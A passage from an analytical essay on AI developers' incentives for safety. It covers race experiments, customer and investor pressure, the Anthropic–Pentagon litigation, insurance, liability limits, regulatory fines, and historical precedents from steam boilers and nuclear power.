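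This works even though a developer can avoid all punishment by refusing to promise. The others are careful only with partners that have made the promise, and they cut corners against everyone else, so a developer that refuses cannot take advantage of a careful rival.

The scheme fails if punishment is weak or harms the punisher too much, because some developers then promise safety and cheat. The model also counts only the developers' gains and losses. Below 33 per cent, taking risks is best for them but could be terrible for everyone else, so this lowest zone would shrink if the model included harm to outsiders.

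Developers would make such promises voluntarily, but Han and colleagues expect legal contracts to enforce them, so the scheme needs courts even though it does not need a common rule. An agreement between competitors to slow down may also raise antitrust concerns. Gan distinguishes agreements on safety standards or the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but says his model does not prove that an exemption from antitrust law would be harmless.

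## An experiment with people in a simulated race

In most of the models above, developers choose the option with the highest payoff, but real people may not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid pairs of strangers to act as rival companies racing for "technological supremacy" and recorded how often they took risks to get ahead.

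### The rules of the race

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in each round. If both players chose Safe, each earned 2p, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 4p. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 4.8p and the Safe player 1.2p. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one, so it averaged about nine. Whoever had moved furthest won £2, and players who tied split it.

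The winner could lose everything, including the prize. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Under the 60 per cent cap, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. Players who lost the race did not face this risk.

The table shows what a player could expect to earn from a nine-round race by making the same choice every time.

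| Cap on the risk | Safe against a Safe rival | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Unsafe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £1.18 | £2.19 | £0.11 | £1.22 |
| 60% | £1.18 | £0.97 | £0.11 | £0.54 |
| 90% | £1.18 | £0.24 | £0.11 | £0.14 |

Under the 10 per cent cap, a player earns more by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. Under the higher caps, a player who must make one choice for the whole race earns the most by matching the rival's, as in the stag hunt. Two Safe players earn at least twice as much as two Unsafe ones under these caps.

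### Two predictions that failed

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often under the 90 per cent cap than under the 60 per cent cap, and players' taste for risk to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The results supported neither prediction.

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onwards. Players chose Unsafe 55.8 per cent of the time under the 60 per cent cap and 56.4 per cent under the 90 per cent cap. A winner who chose Unsafe at the average rate therefore had about a 33 per cent chance of losing everything under the lower cap and a 51 per cent chance under the higher one. The study was too small to rule out a slight effect, but the higher cap is unlikely to have reduced Unsafe play by more than about 6 percentage points.

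To measure players' willingness to take risks, the researchers had each one choose one of six gambles on a coin flip. The safest paid 56p either way, and the riskiest paid either 4p or £1.40. Players who chose riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

The researchers added the 10 per cent cap later, after seeing that people did not behave as their original model predicted. Players under this cap chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, about 8 percentage points more than the others. The difference is only just statistically significant, and is not significant once the analysis allows for the players' age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups also played at different times, and South Africans made up 69 per cent of the players under the 10 per cent cap but only 23 per cent of those under the 60 per cent cap.

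### Why a larger penalty may have changed so little

The strong version of the claim relies on companies becoming more careful as they bear more of the cost of an accident. In this experiment, a 50% larger penalty did not make people more careful. Raising the penalty from small to large may have helped, but most choices were still Unsafe.

The rules partly explain this, because a player needed to be only half a step ahead to win. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a player could win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe once and Safe in the other eight rounds. Even under the 90 per cent cap, this carried only a 10 per cent risk and was worth £1.99 on average, compared with £1.18 for always choosing Safe. Under the 60 per cent cap it was worth £2.06, so the larger penalty reduced the value of a single shortcut by only 7p. A developer that can win a market by skipping one test may be similarly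 hard to deter if its expected penalty rises only a little with each test it skips.

The penalty also fell only on winners. Under the 90 per cent cap, a player whose rival always chose Unsafe could expect 14p from doing the same. By choosing Safe once and Unsafe from then on, the player would lose the race by half a step and keep 33p with no risk. A careless AI developer can cause an accident whether or not it is ahead, so a court would not normally excuse it for being behind.

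People also responded to the money less than a simple theory of incentives implies. Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. When the simulated players responded strongly to earnings, Unsafe play fell almost to zero under the 90 per cent cap. The simulation came closest to the real players' behaviour when the simulated players responded very little to earnings and switched strategy at random more often.

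### Copying a rival's risks

After the two predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. They had not planned these analyses, so the results are better for suggesting a new experiment than for testing a theory.

The clearest pattern is that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the fullest analysis, among players who had just chosen Safe, a rival's last choice being Unsafe multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). That would raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to 65 per cent. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the odds were multiplied by about 2.7.

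The pattern is weaker in the type of analysis the researchers registered in advance, where the coefficient falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057) and the odds rise by only a third. That analysis allows for some pairs taking more risks than others throughout the race. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from habits a pair settled into early, rather than from one player reacting to the other's latest move. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating the coefficients as the effect of one move on the next.

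Players in another kind of contest also seem to match their rivals. *Contests with sequential moves* (2024) describes an experiment in which people chose how much to invest to win. When everyone chose at once, they invested about 50 per cent more than a player who maximised expected earnings would. When some chose before others, the first players invested about as much as theory predicted, but later players tended to match them and so invested too much. If executives behave the same way, models that assume careful calculation may understate how hard companies race.

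Copying could also help safety, because players can copy Safe choices as well as Unsafe ones. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend transparency, monitoring and credible commitments to interrupt the cycle, but they did not test them. Players in the experiment could already see each other's choices, progress and accumulated risk, and most choices were still Unsafe. Talking and making binding promises, which the players could not do, may matter more than watching a rival.

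### Does falling behind make people reckless?

The paper's title suggests that it does, but this result depends on what both players did in the previous round. If both had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds that a player would choose Unsafe by about 26 per cent (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048), so a player who was further behind was more likely to choose Unsafe.

If the player had just chosen Unsafe, however, that coefficient rises by 0.466 to +0.170, so a larger lead goes with more risk-taking. The table combines the paper's coefficients for each of the four situations.

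| Previous round | Change in the odds of Unsafe for each extra step ahead | Chance of Unsafe with one extra step, if otherwise 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −26% | 43% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −8% | 48% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +19% | 54% |
| Both chose Unsafe | +23% | 55% |

Players chose Unsafe 58 per cent of the time, so rounds in which both chose Safe were a minority. A single coefficient for all four situations was slightly positive and not statistically significant. The −0.296 estimate also shrinks to −0.238 (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out what each player did in the first round. So the experiment provides little evidence that people who fall behind generally become more reckless.

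Experiments on patent races, in which people pay to advance towards a prize, also give little support to the idea. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had 94 people compete in 470 races. In each round, a player chose an effort of 0, 1 or 2, and more effort cost more money. The first to reach 16 points won five Canadian dollars. In the longer races, tied players averaged an effort of 1.65, leaders 1.47 and followers 0.84. About 95 per cent of players who started with a lead won.

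Theory predicts much of this, since a player who is well behind has little reason to keep investing in a prize that will probably go to someone else. Players who were level also tried hard, which fits Dafoe's argument that competitive pressure is strongest when rivals are close. But other patent race experiments have had different results. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) found that leaders did not invest more than followers, except perhaps when the followers were far behind.

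Followers may behave differently in the two kinds of race because a follower in Kassab and Xie's experiment had to spend more money to catch up, while a follower in the race between Safe and Unsafe could move faster and earn more in the same round. A developer that can catch up only by buying billions of dollars' worth of chips may give up, but one that can catch up by cutting its testing has more reason to try.

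### From players to companies

The stakes in the 2026 experiment were small. Players received £2 for about 20 minutes and could earn a bonus of up to £5. They could lose what they had won but none of their own money, so some may have treated the race as a game. A company's executives have much more to lose and can pay lawyers and risk analysts to work out what a larger penalty would mean. They might therefore respond more strongly to a larger penalty than these players did.

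Two other features limit what the experiment can show about the strong version of the claim. It had no customers, so players could not earn more by offering a safer product. An Unsafe choice also harmed nobody outside the race, so the experiment did not test whether people would give up money to protect strangers.

Every player also faced a rival under the same rules. Without a group that played alone, nobody can tell how much of the Unsafe play came from competition and how much from the higher pay for each Unsafe choice.

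### When competition itself varies

An earlier experiment did include people who worked without a rival. In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, Tiokhin and Derex (2019) gave 260 students a series of grids, each with 25 hidden tiles. The students could uncover as many tiles as they liked before guessing whether most of the 25 were yellow or blue. A correct guess earned 15 cents and a wrong one cost 15 cents. Uncovering more tiles made a guess more reliable but took time, much as testing a product before launch makes it more reliable but takes time.

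Some students worked alone, while others competed against the recorded times of an earlier student. If the earlier student had guessed correctly, a competitor could earn money only by guessing correctly in less time. Competition led students to uncover 3.7 fewer tiles per grid and made them 7 percentage points less likely to guess correctly. The researchers had published their method and predictions in advance, and the results matched the predictions.

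In another version, students had to solve an arithmetic problem before they could uncover each tile, so they could also beat a rival by solving the problems faster. Tiokhin and Derex found no evidence that competition made them do so. Students who faced competition uncovered 3.1 fewer tiles, and their accuracy again fell by 7 percentage points. Other experiments have found that competition increases effort. Tiokhin and Derex suggest that their students may have guessed early because it was easier than doing arithmetic faster.

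This study is better evidence than the 2026 experiment that a race can make people check less, because only some of the students had a rival. A direct financial penalty for mistakes did not prevent the effect. But the amounts were again small, and the competition rules softened the penalty, because a student who guessed after a rival had guessed correctly lost nothing by being wrong.

Data from working scientists suggest that the effect also occurs outside games with small prizes. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied a public database of protein structures (the molecules' three-dimensional shapes). Structures that seemed more valuable in advance attracted more competition, and scientists finished them sooner but did lower-quality work. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests that the reward for being first caused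 at least some of the haste. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures has cost between $1.5bn and $8.8bn since the database began in 1971.

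## What customers, insurers and courts make developers pay for

Unlike the players in these experiments, AI developers have customers, can be sued, and can buy insurance against some risks. In the formula for the hypothetical $100m safety measure, customers who pay more for a safer product raise *R*, the developer's extra revenue. Courts raise *s*, the share of the harm that the developer bears, and insurers charge a yearly premium to cover part of that share.

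### Which customers ask for safety

Developers sell to businesses, consumers and governments, and also use their own models internally. In *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), Geoffrey Gertz and Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, expect these four markets to demand different amounts of safety. They predict that businesses and governments will demand more because they tend to avoid risk. Consumers know less about what they are buying, and more of the harm may fall on other people.

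A developer that uses its best model only for its own work has no buyer to satisfy. Gertz and Kilcrease warn that governments will find it hard to manage the risks of such use because outsiders can't see it. They want the law to require all developers to tell the government about the most severe risks.

These are predictions, and the evidence of what buyers do is mostly anecdotal. When GitHub launched Copilot, its AI coding assistant, customers worried that it would expose them to intellectual property claims. Speaking of Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025), "All his customers were wary of adopting it." Kvist has a commercial interest in this story because he runs the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which wants to insure businesses against such risks, and Friedman has invested in it. The customers also feared a loss of their own,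 so a developer could win them over with customer-facing safety, such as a filter for copied code, without doing anything for strangers.

### What investors do with bad news

Investors could reward safety by paying more for shares in careful companies, but they can judge only what they hear about, and a company that reports an incident may look worse than one that keeps quiet. After Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that attackers had misused its models, Takshashila Institution's *AI Safety is a Market Failure* (2025) argued that markets have historically punished such disclosures. A company that discloses misuse may face a lower valuation, closer attention from regulators and a damaged reputation.

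If that is right, investors discourage incident reporting, which is part of safety infrastructure. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965bn in June 2026, so even a 1 per cent fall would cost its owners almost $10bn. A law that made every developer report incidents would remove most of the disadvantage of reporting, because a developer's rivals would have to report too.

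The same valuation also shows that the disclosure did Anthropic no visible lasting damage. But investors may simply have been buying a share of a fast-growing business rather than rewarding honesty. Days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development. Its critics have long called such warnings "doom marketing", meaning that talk of danger advertises the product's power. If they are right, investors may pay for warnings about risk whether or not the company reduces that risk.

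### A customer that penalised limits on use

In 2026 the US government, one of the customers that Gertz and Kilcrease expect to be risk-averse, punished Anthropic for its safety rules. Judge Rita Lin recounted the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's terms for the military forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without human involvement. The Pentagon knew this when it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200m.

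That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that existing law was not written for the amount of surveillance AI makes possible. Both limits are mainly public-protecting safety, because they protect people whom a weapon might hit by mistake or the government might watch.

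In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. In February he told Anthropic's representatives that their concerns were "understandable" but that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from". He gave the company until 27 February to agree, and threatened otherwise to declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without its limits on use. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

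Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The results so far are split:

- *California, 27 August 2026.* Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had denied it a fair process, and had no basis for treating it as a saboteur.
- *Washington, D.C., 25 September 2026.* An appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

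The law in the California case is mostly about malicious conduct, whereas the law in the Washington case covers anyone able to deny or disrupt the use of a technology. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that the Pentagon therefore did not have to show that Anthropic had bad intentions. The appeals judges said they had no reason to doubt that the company's intentions were noble. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress intended.

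The judges also emphasised different facts. Lin noted that the two limits on military use existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic could not enforce them through software or see how the Pentagon used Claude. Katsas relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into the model. The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work, though other agencies may still buy it. Anthropic said it was considering seeking further review.

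Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes, so Anthropic could have lost the contract even without the blacklisting. That loss would be a market penalty. The contract's $200m is about 0.02 per cent of Anthropic's $965bn value, so the company can afford to refuse, but a startup that depended on defence work might not be able to. The wider penalties came from the government's legal powers and could have cost far more. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, which covered only defence work, and described the stakes for Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to MeriTalk. Lin, who was considering the ban on all business with contractors, found that the government's actions threatened to cripple the company.

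Gertz and Kilcrease are probably right that governments avoid risk, but the risk that worried the Pentagon was that software might refuse an order during an operation. A cautious customer can therefore want fewer safeguards. Gertz and Kilcrease also recommend that governments use their purchases to encourage safe AI, but Hegseth's contract term shows that a government can also use its purchases to push every supplier away from it.

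### How insurance could reward care

An insurer that pays for a developer's accidents has a reason to find out how careful the developer is. Suppose a policy pays up to $100m and the chance of a claim for the full amount is 2 per cent a year. The insurer expects to pay out $2m a year and charges $2.6m, which also covers its own costs and profit. An auditor then finds that better monitoring would halve the chance of a claim. If the insurer cuts the premium in proportion, the developer saves $1.3m a year and will adopt the monitoring if it costs less than that.

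Insurers can also use *exclusions*, which are clauses that remove certain losses from a policy's cover. If a policy excludes accidents caused by untested models, a developer that skips the tests bears those losses itself. An insurer may also refuse to sell cover until an auditor has inspected the developer. This gives the developer a strong reason to cooperate if its business customers will buy only from insured suppliers.

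AIUC wants to build this system for AI. Its proposal, *Underwriting Superintelligence*, combines insurance with safety standards and independent audits. Cristian Trout, who works for AIUC, says in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that the company is writing the standards, arranging the audits and building the risk models that insurers need to set prices. A developer that passes an audit would pay less for cover and could show the result to customers. Trout sees a precedent in the fire insurance that Benjamin Franklin promoted in Philadelphia. The proposal appeals to supporters of the strong version because it needs no common rule.

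How much a developer gains by reducing its risk depends on whether the insurer can see how careful the developer is. The table shows what the developer in the example gains each year by halving its risk.

| Arrangement | Yearly gain from halving the risk |
|---|---|
| No insurance | $1m |
| Insurance at a fixed price | Nothing |
| Insurance priced after an audit | $1.3m |

Insurance gives a developer an incentive for safety only when it comes with audits. Without insurance, being careful cuts the developer's expected loss from $2m to $1m. With a fixed premium, the insurer gets that whole benefit, so the developer has less reason to be careful than if it were uninsured.

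Even well-priced insurance premiums reflect only the losses that the developer would otherwise have to pay. If courts don't hold a developer responsible for a stranger's injury, its insurer owes nothing and has no reason to charge for that risk. A policy limit has a similar effect. An insurer that owes at most $100m pays the same whether an accident does $100m of damage or $5tn, so it has reason to charge for the likelihood of such an accident but not for damage above the limit.

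### What insurers cover now

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that some large insurers have begun to exclude AI risk from their policies as AI-related losses appear on their books, while a few specialist insurers and many startups are trying to fill the gaps. Trout did the research before he joined AIUC, but the company stands to gain if readers accept his conclusion.

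GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reaches a similar conclusion about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Ordinary business policies currently cover much of the risk without mentioning AI or charging for it, which insurers call *silent coverage*. Agents' capabilities also seem to be improving faster than their reliability, which makes them harder to insure.

Silent coverage gives a business the worst incentive in the table above, because a careless user of AI pays the same premium as a careful one. An exclusion restores the incentive to be careful, since the business pays for its own accidents, but it removes the insurer's reason to send auditors or give advice. Neither arrangement does what AIUC proposes. At its launch in July 2025, AIUC told Fortune that it was working with several business customers and insurers but could not yet name them.

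The early AI insurance market mostly covers businesses that use AI. A bank that insures itself against a chatbot's mistakes will press its supplier for a more reliable chatbot. This pressure supports safety for customers, but it has much less effect on whether the supplier trains a model that could help someone attack a power grid.

### Safeguards that followed lawsuits and investigations

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old, died by suicide in February 2024 after using a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, was among the parents who sued the company. Character.AI announced new safety features only after lawsuits had begun, and later agreed to settle cases alleging that its chatbot had contributed to suicides and mental health crises among young people.

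This pressure did not come from customers, although the victims were customers. A teenager who is deeply attached to a chatbot is unlikely to switch to a safer one, and his parents may not know that he uses it. Courts can therefore add pressure even for measures that protect a company's own users, when those users don't notice the danger.

OpenAI also faces a growing number of lawsuits over suicides. The family of 16-year-old Adam Raine alleges that ChatGPT helped him explore methods of suicide. OpenAI replied that he had been at risk before he used the chatbot and that he had broken its terms of use. If courts accept such defences, *s* will be low even for harm to a developer's own customers. If they reject them, every company that offers a chatbot to the public will have a reason to add safeguards, even if it has not been sued.

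The people harmed by Grok, xAI's chatbot, were often not its customers. Reports that people were using it to remove women's clothing from photographs first appeared in May 2025. The practice spread rapidly in early January 2026, and Grok produced more than 4.4 million images in nine days, including 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had made about 23,000 sexualised images of children over 11 days. xAI at first answered journalists with the automated message "Legacy Media Lies". It added technical limits after Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened an investigation.

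Any pressure from customers and advertisers had not ended the abuse, which was still possible about eight months after the first reports. The order of events suggests that legal pressure led xAI to act, but public anger also peaked in those weeks and may have influenced the company as much as Bonta did. xAI also restricted image generation to paying subscribers, which critics described as making money from the abuse. A safeguard adopted after legal pressure may therefore still bring the company revenue.

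In the cases of Character.AI and Grok, the developers added safeguards after their products had caused harm and they had come under pressure. This can work for small, repeated harms, because a company can learn from the early victims' lawsuits and protect later users, but it offers little protection against a single disaster.

A developer can also respond to liability by trying to change the law. OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have given AI companies broad protection from lawsuits. It withdrew its support in May 2026, according to X-Risk Daily (2026), a news digest. Had the bill passed with that protection, *s* would have fallen for every developer it covered, even though their models would have been just as dangerous.

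### A $5tn attack and an $800bn company

Liability is weakest for the largest harms. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes a hypothetical example from Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration. Someone uses an Anthropic model in a cyberattack that does $5tn of damage when Anthropic is worth $800bn. Even if all the victims' lawsuits succeed, they can take no more than $800bn from the company. Ball concludes that companies have "little incentive" to prevent such disasters if doing so costs them money today.

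Suppose a safety measure costs $2bn and lowers the chance of this attack by 0.1 percentage points. On average, it saves society $5bn (0.1% of $5tn) but saves the company at most $0.8bn (0.1% of $800bn), so a company that cares only about profit will not adopt it.

| Most the company can lose | Its expected saving | Net gain after the $2bn cost |
|---|---|---|
| $400bn | $0.4bn | −$1.6bn |
| $800bn | $0.8bn | −$1.2bn |
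| $2tn | $2bn | $0 |
| $5tn | $5bn | +$3bn |

The company would have to be worth $2tn before the measure paid for itself, because *s* would have to reach 40 per cent. The company's assets limit *s* to 16 per cent, and even a stricter court could not make it pay more than it has.

The first row reflects Ryan Baker's view that the limit is lower than the company's market value, because much of that value is goodwill, which disappears when a company is in serious trouble. He guesses that claims of $400bn would bankrupt a company worth $800bn, and that further claims would make no difference to it.

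Lawyers call a company *judgment-proof* when it can't pay everything it owes. Lawfare explains that the victims bear the rest of the loss, so the company has no financial reason to add precautions against it. Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125bn of damage, which a company worth $800bn might survive. The Covid-19 pandemic, which Oxford Law Blogs (2025) uses for comparison, cost the United States an estimated $16tn, more than any AI company could pay. A company also has no financial reason to reduce the damage from a disaster that would ruin it anyway. A safeguard that cut the damage from $5tn to $1tn would save society $4tn but wouldn't save the company any money.

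Baker thinks "little incentive" goes too far, because the prospect of bankruptcy is still a large incentive. He estimates that if the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, its expected cost is $500m to society but only $40m to the company (1 in 10,000 of $400bn). The company therefore bears 8 per cent of the expected harm.

Its safety spending falls by less than that figure suggests, because the first precautions do the most good. Baker's numbers imply that every $20m of spending reduces the risk tenfold. On that assumption, the company would choose to spend $13.3m, while society would want it to spend $35.2m. So the company spends 38 per cent of the ideal amount even though it bears only 8 per cent of the harm. But the missing money matters a great deal. The company's choice leaves society with an expected loss of about $109m, compared with $8.7m at the ideal level. (Baker gives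 $122m for the first figure, which seems to include the company's own spending.)

Self-interest may be enough to make developers adopt cheap and effective measures, even when the possible harm far exceeds what a company can pay, but it is not enough for expensive ones. These calculations all assume that a court would hold the developer liable for what a criminal did with its model, which is far from certain.

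### Ways round the limit

If a disaster would bankrupt a company, courts could charge it for that risk earlier, when it has a smaller accident. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, argues in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that liability can make developers take account of the harm they risk doing to third parties. Where that harm would be too large to compensate, he would let courts add *punitive damages*, which go beyond the victim's own loss, in smaller cases where the developer can still pay.

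Suppose the same carelessness creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of the $5tn attack and a 1 in 100 chance of a $10m accident. A company with $400bn could not pay the other $4.6tn of damage from the attack, which at odds of 1 in 10,000 is an expected $460m. To recover that through the smaller accident, which is 100 times as likely, a court would have to award $46bn in punitive damages. The company could pay this, so the threat would deter carelessness. But the punitive damages would be 4,600 times the victim's harm, and it is hard to imagine a court awarding that much.

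Punitive damages could also lead a company to prevent the small accidents that get it sued but do nothing about the risk of a large one. People would then lose the early warnings that small accidents provide. Weil proposes awarding these damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk. If a chatbot leaks a customer's address, better data protection would probably do little to prevent a cyberattack, so the company would pay ordinary damages. If an AI agent breaks into a company's network during a routine task, better containment might have prevented both the break-in and something much worse, so the developer would pay punitive damages as well. Courts would have to make difficult technical judgements to tell these cases apart.

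Compulsory insurance could also help by making more money available than the developer has. Supporters argue that insurance can help most with catastrophic accidents, where market discipline is weakest and people are most likely to misjudge the risk. They would make cover compulsory for catastrophes but not for routine losses, and encourage developers to form a *mutual*, an insurer owned by the companies it insures. All members would help pay for a disaster at any one of them, so each would have a reason to check that the others were being careful. Supporters would forbid a developer to use a *captive*, an insurer that it owns and that covers nobody else, because the developer would then still bear its own losses.

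Such a requirement would be a common rule, and the fact that supporters of insurance ask for one counts against the strong version. They think the market could do a lot to regulate AI developers, but only after the law has made developers buy the right kind of cover. Even then, a mutual would be unlikely to hold $5tn, so victims would still bear part of the largest losses.

### Fines and audits created by law

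A regulator can fine a company for careless behaviour before anyone is hurt, so the company's assets need not limit the incentive in the same way. Under its AI Act, the EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. It has had this power only since August 2026, so there has been very little time to judge how it will use it.

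For a company with a turnover of $50bn, the maximum fine would be $1.5bn. Suppose this is the $800bn company that declined to spend $2bn on a safety measure because it would lose $1.2bn by doing so. The threat of a fine would change its decision if it expected at least an 80 per cent chance of the maximum fine for omitting the measure. A regulator would have to be very good at detecting violations and willing to punish them severely to create that expectation. If adopting the measure would lose the company only $100m, a chance of about 7 per cent would be enough. Fines of this size can therefore get companies to adopt measures that nearly pay for themselves, but are less likely to get them to adopt the most expensive ones.

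Money that companies spend to satisfy a regulator may also achieve less than money they choose to spend. Baker considers the possibility that compelled spending is only half as effective. In his example, the company would choose to spend $13.3m, and would spend it well. The best rule would make it spend about another $32m, and would still cut society's total cost, including the harm that remains, almost in half, from about $122m to about $62m. This assumes that the regulator sets the amount sensibly.

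Audits would help regulators, insurers and courts, all of whom need to know what a developer has done. Requirements to undergo them come from law rather than the market. In May 2026 OpenAI endorsed Illinois legislation that requires third-party safety audits, the first time it had backed such a requirement in a state, according to X-Risk Daily. X-Risk Daily also reports that Ball and Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden administration on AI, have asked Congress to make outside audits of developers' safety claims compulsory.

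In a voluntary version, a government licenses private auditors and developers decide whether to use them. Developers that pass an audit get a certificate, which may improve their reputation and give them some protection from lawsuits. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, points out that this is less of a market solution than it appears, because the auditors' access to secret systems, power to demand information and authority to withdraw a certificate all depend on the state.

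Kristian Stout's other objection, which also applies to compulsory audits, is that the developer pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest. A law could reduce the problem by letting the regulator choose the auditor and charging developers a fee, but Stout doubts that audits of whole AI systems are the right approach. He would prefer clear rules against particular kinds of misuse, with closer monitoring of who can use the most dangerous capabilities, perhaps through identity checks like those banks run on their customers.

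## How safety spread in other industries

Long before AI, companies sold dangerous products whose risks buyers could not judge, and let outsiders bear some of the harm. The five industries in the table dealt with these problems in different ways, some much more successfully than others.

| Industry | Who bore the harm | Could buyers see the risk? | Who could punish a careless company? |
|---|---|---|---|
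| Steam boilers | Factory owners, workers and steamboat passengers | Rarely, without an inspector | Insurers, and later the state |
| US nuclear power | The operator, its neighbours and, through lost public trust, every other operator | No | The regulator, the industry's own insurer and other operators |
| Chemicals | Workers and people living near plants | No | Regulators and courts, but hardly ever the trade association |
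| Cars | Drivers and passengers, but also pedestrians | Only after someone published crash tests | Regulators and courts, and then buyers too |
| Cybersecurity | Often the people whose records thieves stole | Seldom | Regulators, courts and sometimes insurers |

### Steam boilers

In the 1850s a steam boiler exploded in the United States almost every four days, according to Munich Re's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*. Most people called the explosions "acts of God", and factory owners expected each one to kill a worker or two. In 1865 the boilers of the *Sultana*, a Mississippi steamboat, exploded and killed more than 1,800 people.

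Members of a group called the Polytechnic Club thought boiler explosions were preventable, and in 1866 some of them helped found the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which inspected the boilers it insured. In a report that Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* printed in 1869, the company said it had 2,500 boilers in its care and that only one, in Providence, had suffered damage that month. An inspector went there at once, and the company paid for the repair. Because the company paid for repairs, it made money by finding weak plates before they burst, so its interest largely coincided with that of the factory workers.

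This is the best example of a market producing safety without a common rule, but the evidence is thin. The 1869 report covers one month and comes from a company that sold insurance, and owners who bought its policies may already have been more careful than those who didn't.

An owner could also refuse the insurance and run a bad boiler. Binding rules came about 40 years after the insurer did. Following an accident in 1906, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) appointed a five-person board to write boiler rules, which the Massachusetts legislature endorsed. The rules limited cast-iron boilers, for example, to a pressure of 25 pounds per square inch. The society's first full code followed in 1914. According to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*, some manufacturers objected to limits on pressure, and several railroad managers wanted different inspection requirements.

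The insurer was on the other side of that argument. It was an original contributor to the code, according to Operations Engineer's *HSB honoured by ASME for 100 years of boiler safety* (2014). Its inspectors had spent decades learning why boilers fail, and a legislature would have struggled to get that knowledge elsewhere. The law therefore took a method developed by the market and extended it to owners who had not chosen it.

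### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident also hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, cite research that found that electric utilities as a group lost market value. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year to inspect its own plants, and Barnett and King quote its founding chairman's conclusion that "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee".

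INPO's inspectors visit each plant about once every 17 months and judge it against standards stricter than the law's. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by the US Congress's auditors, notes that INPO has no legal authority over the plants. It relies on pressure from other operators. Chief executives must attend the meeting where INPO discusses its evaluations, and those with bad plants must answer for them in front of their peers. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, paid more attention to the plants that other executives were watching. He told Claims Journal (2010) that he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear reactors but knew less about two of its coal-fired units.

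This pressure has led companies to make expensive safety decisions. During its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay starting them until they fixed particular safety problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Markets are worst at producing this kind of safety, which protects the public, so INPO looks like strong evidence for self-regulation.

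But INPO had a good deal of help:

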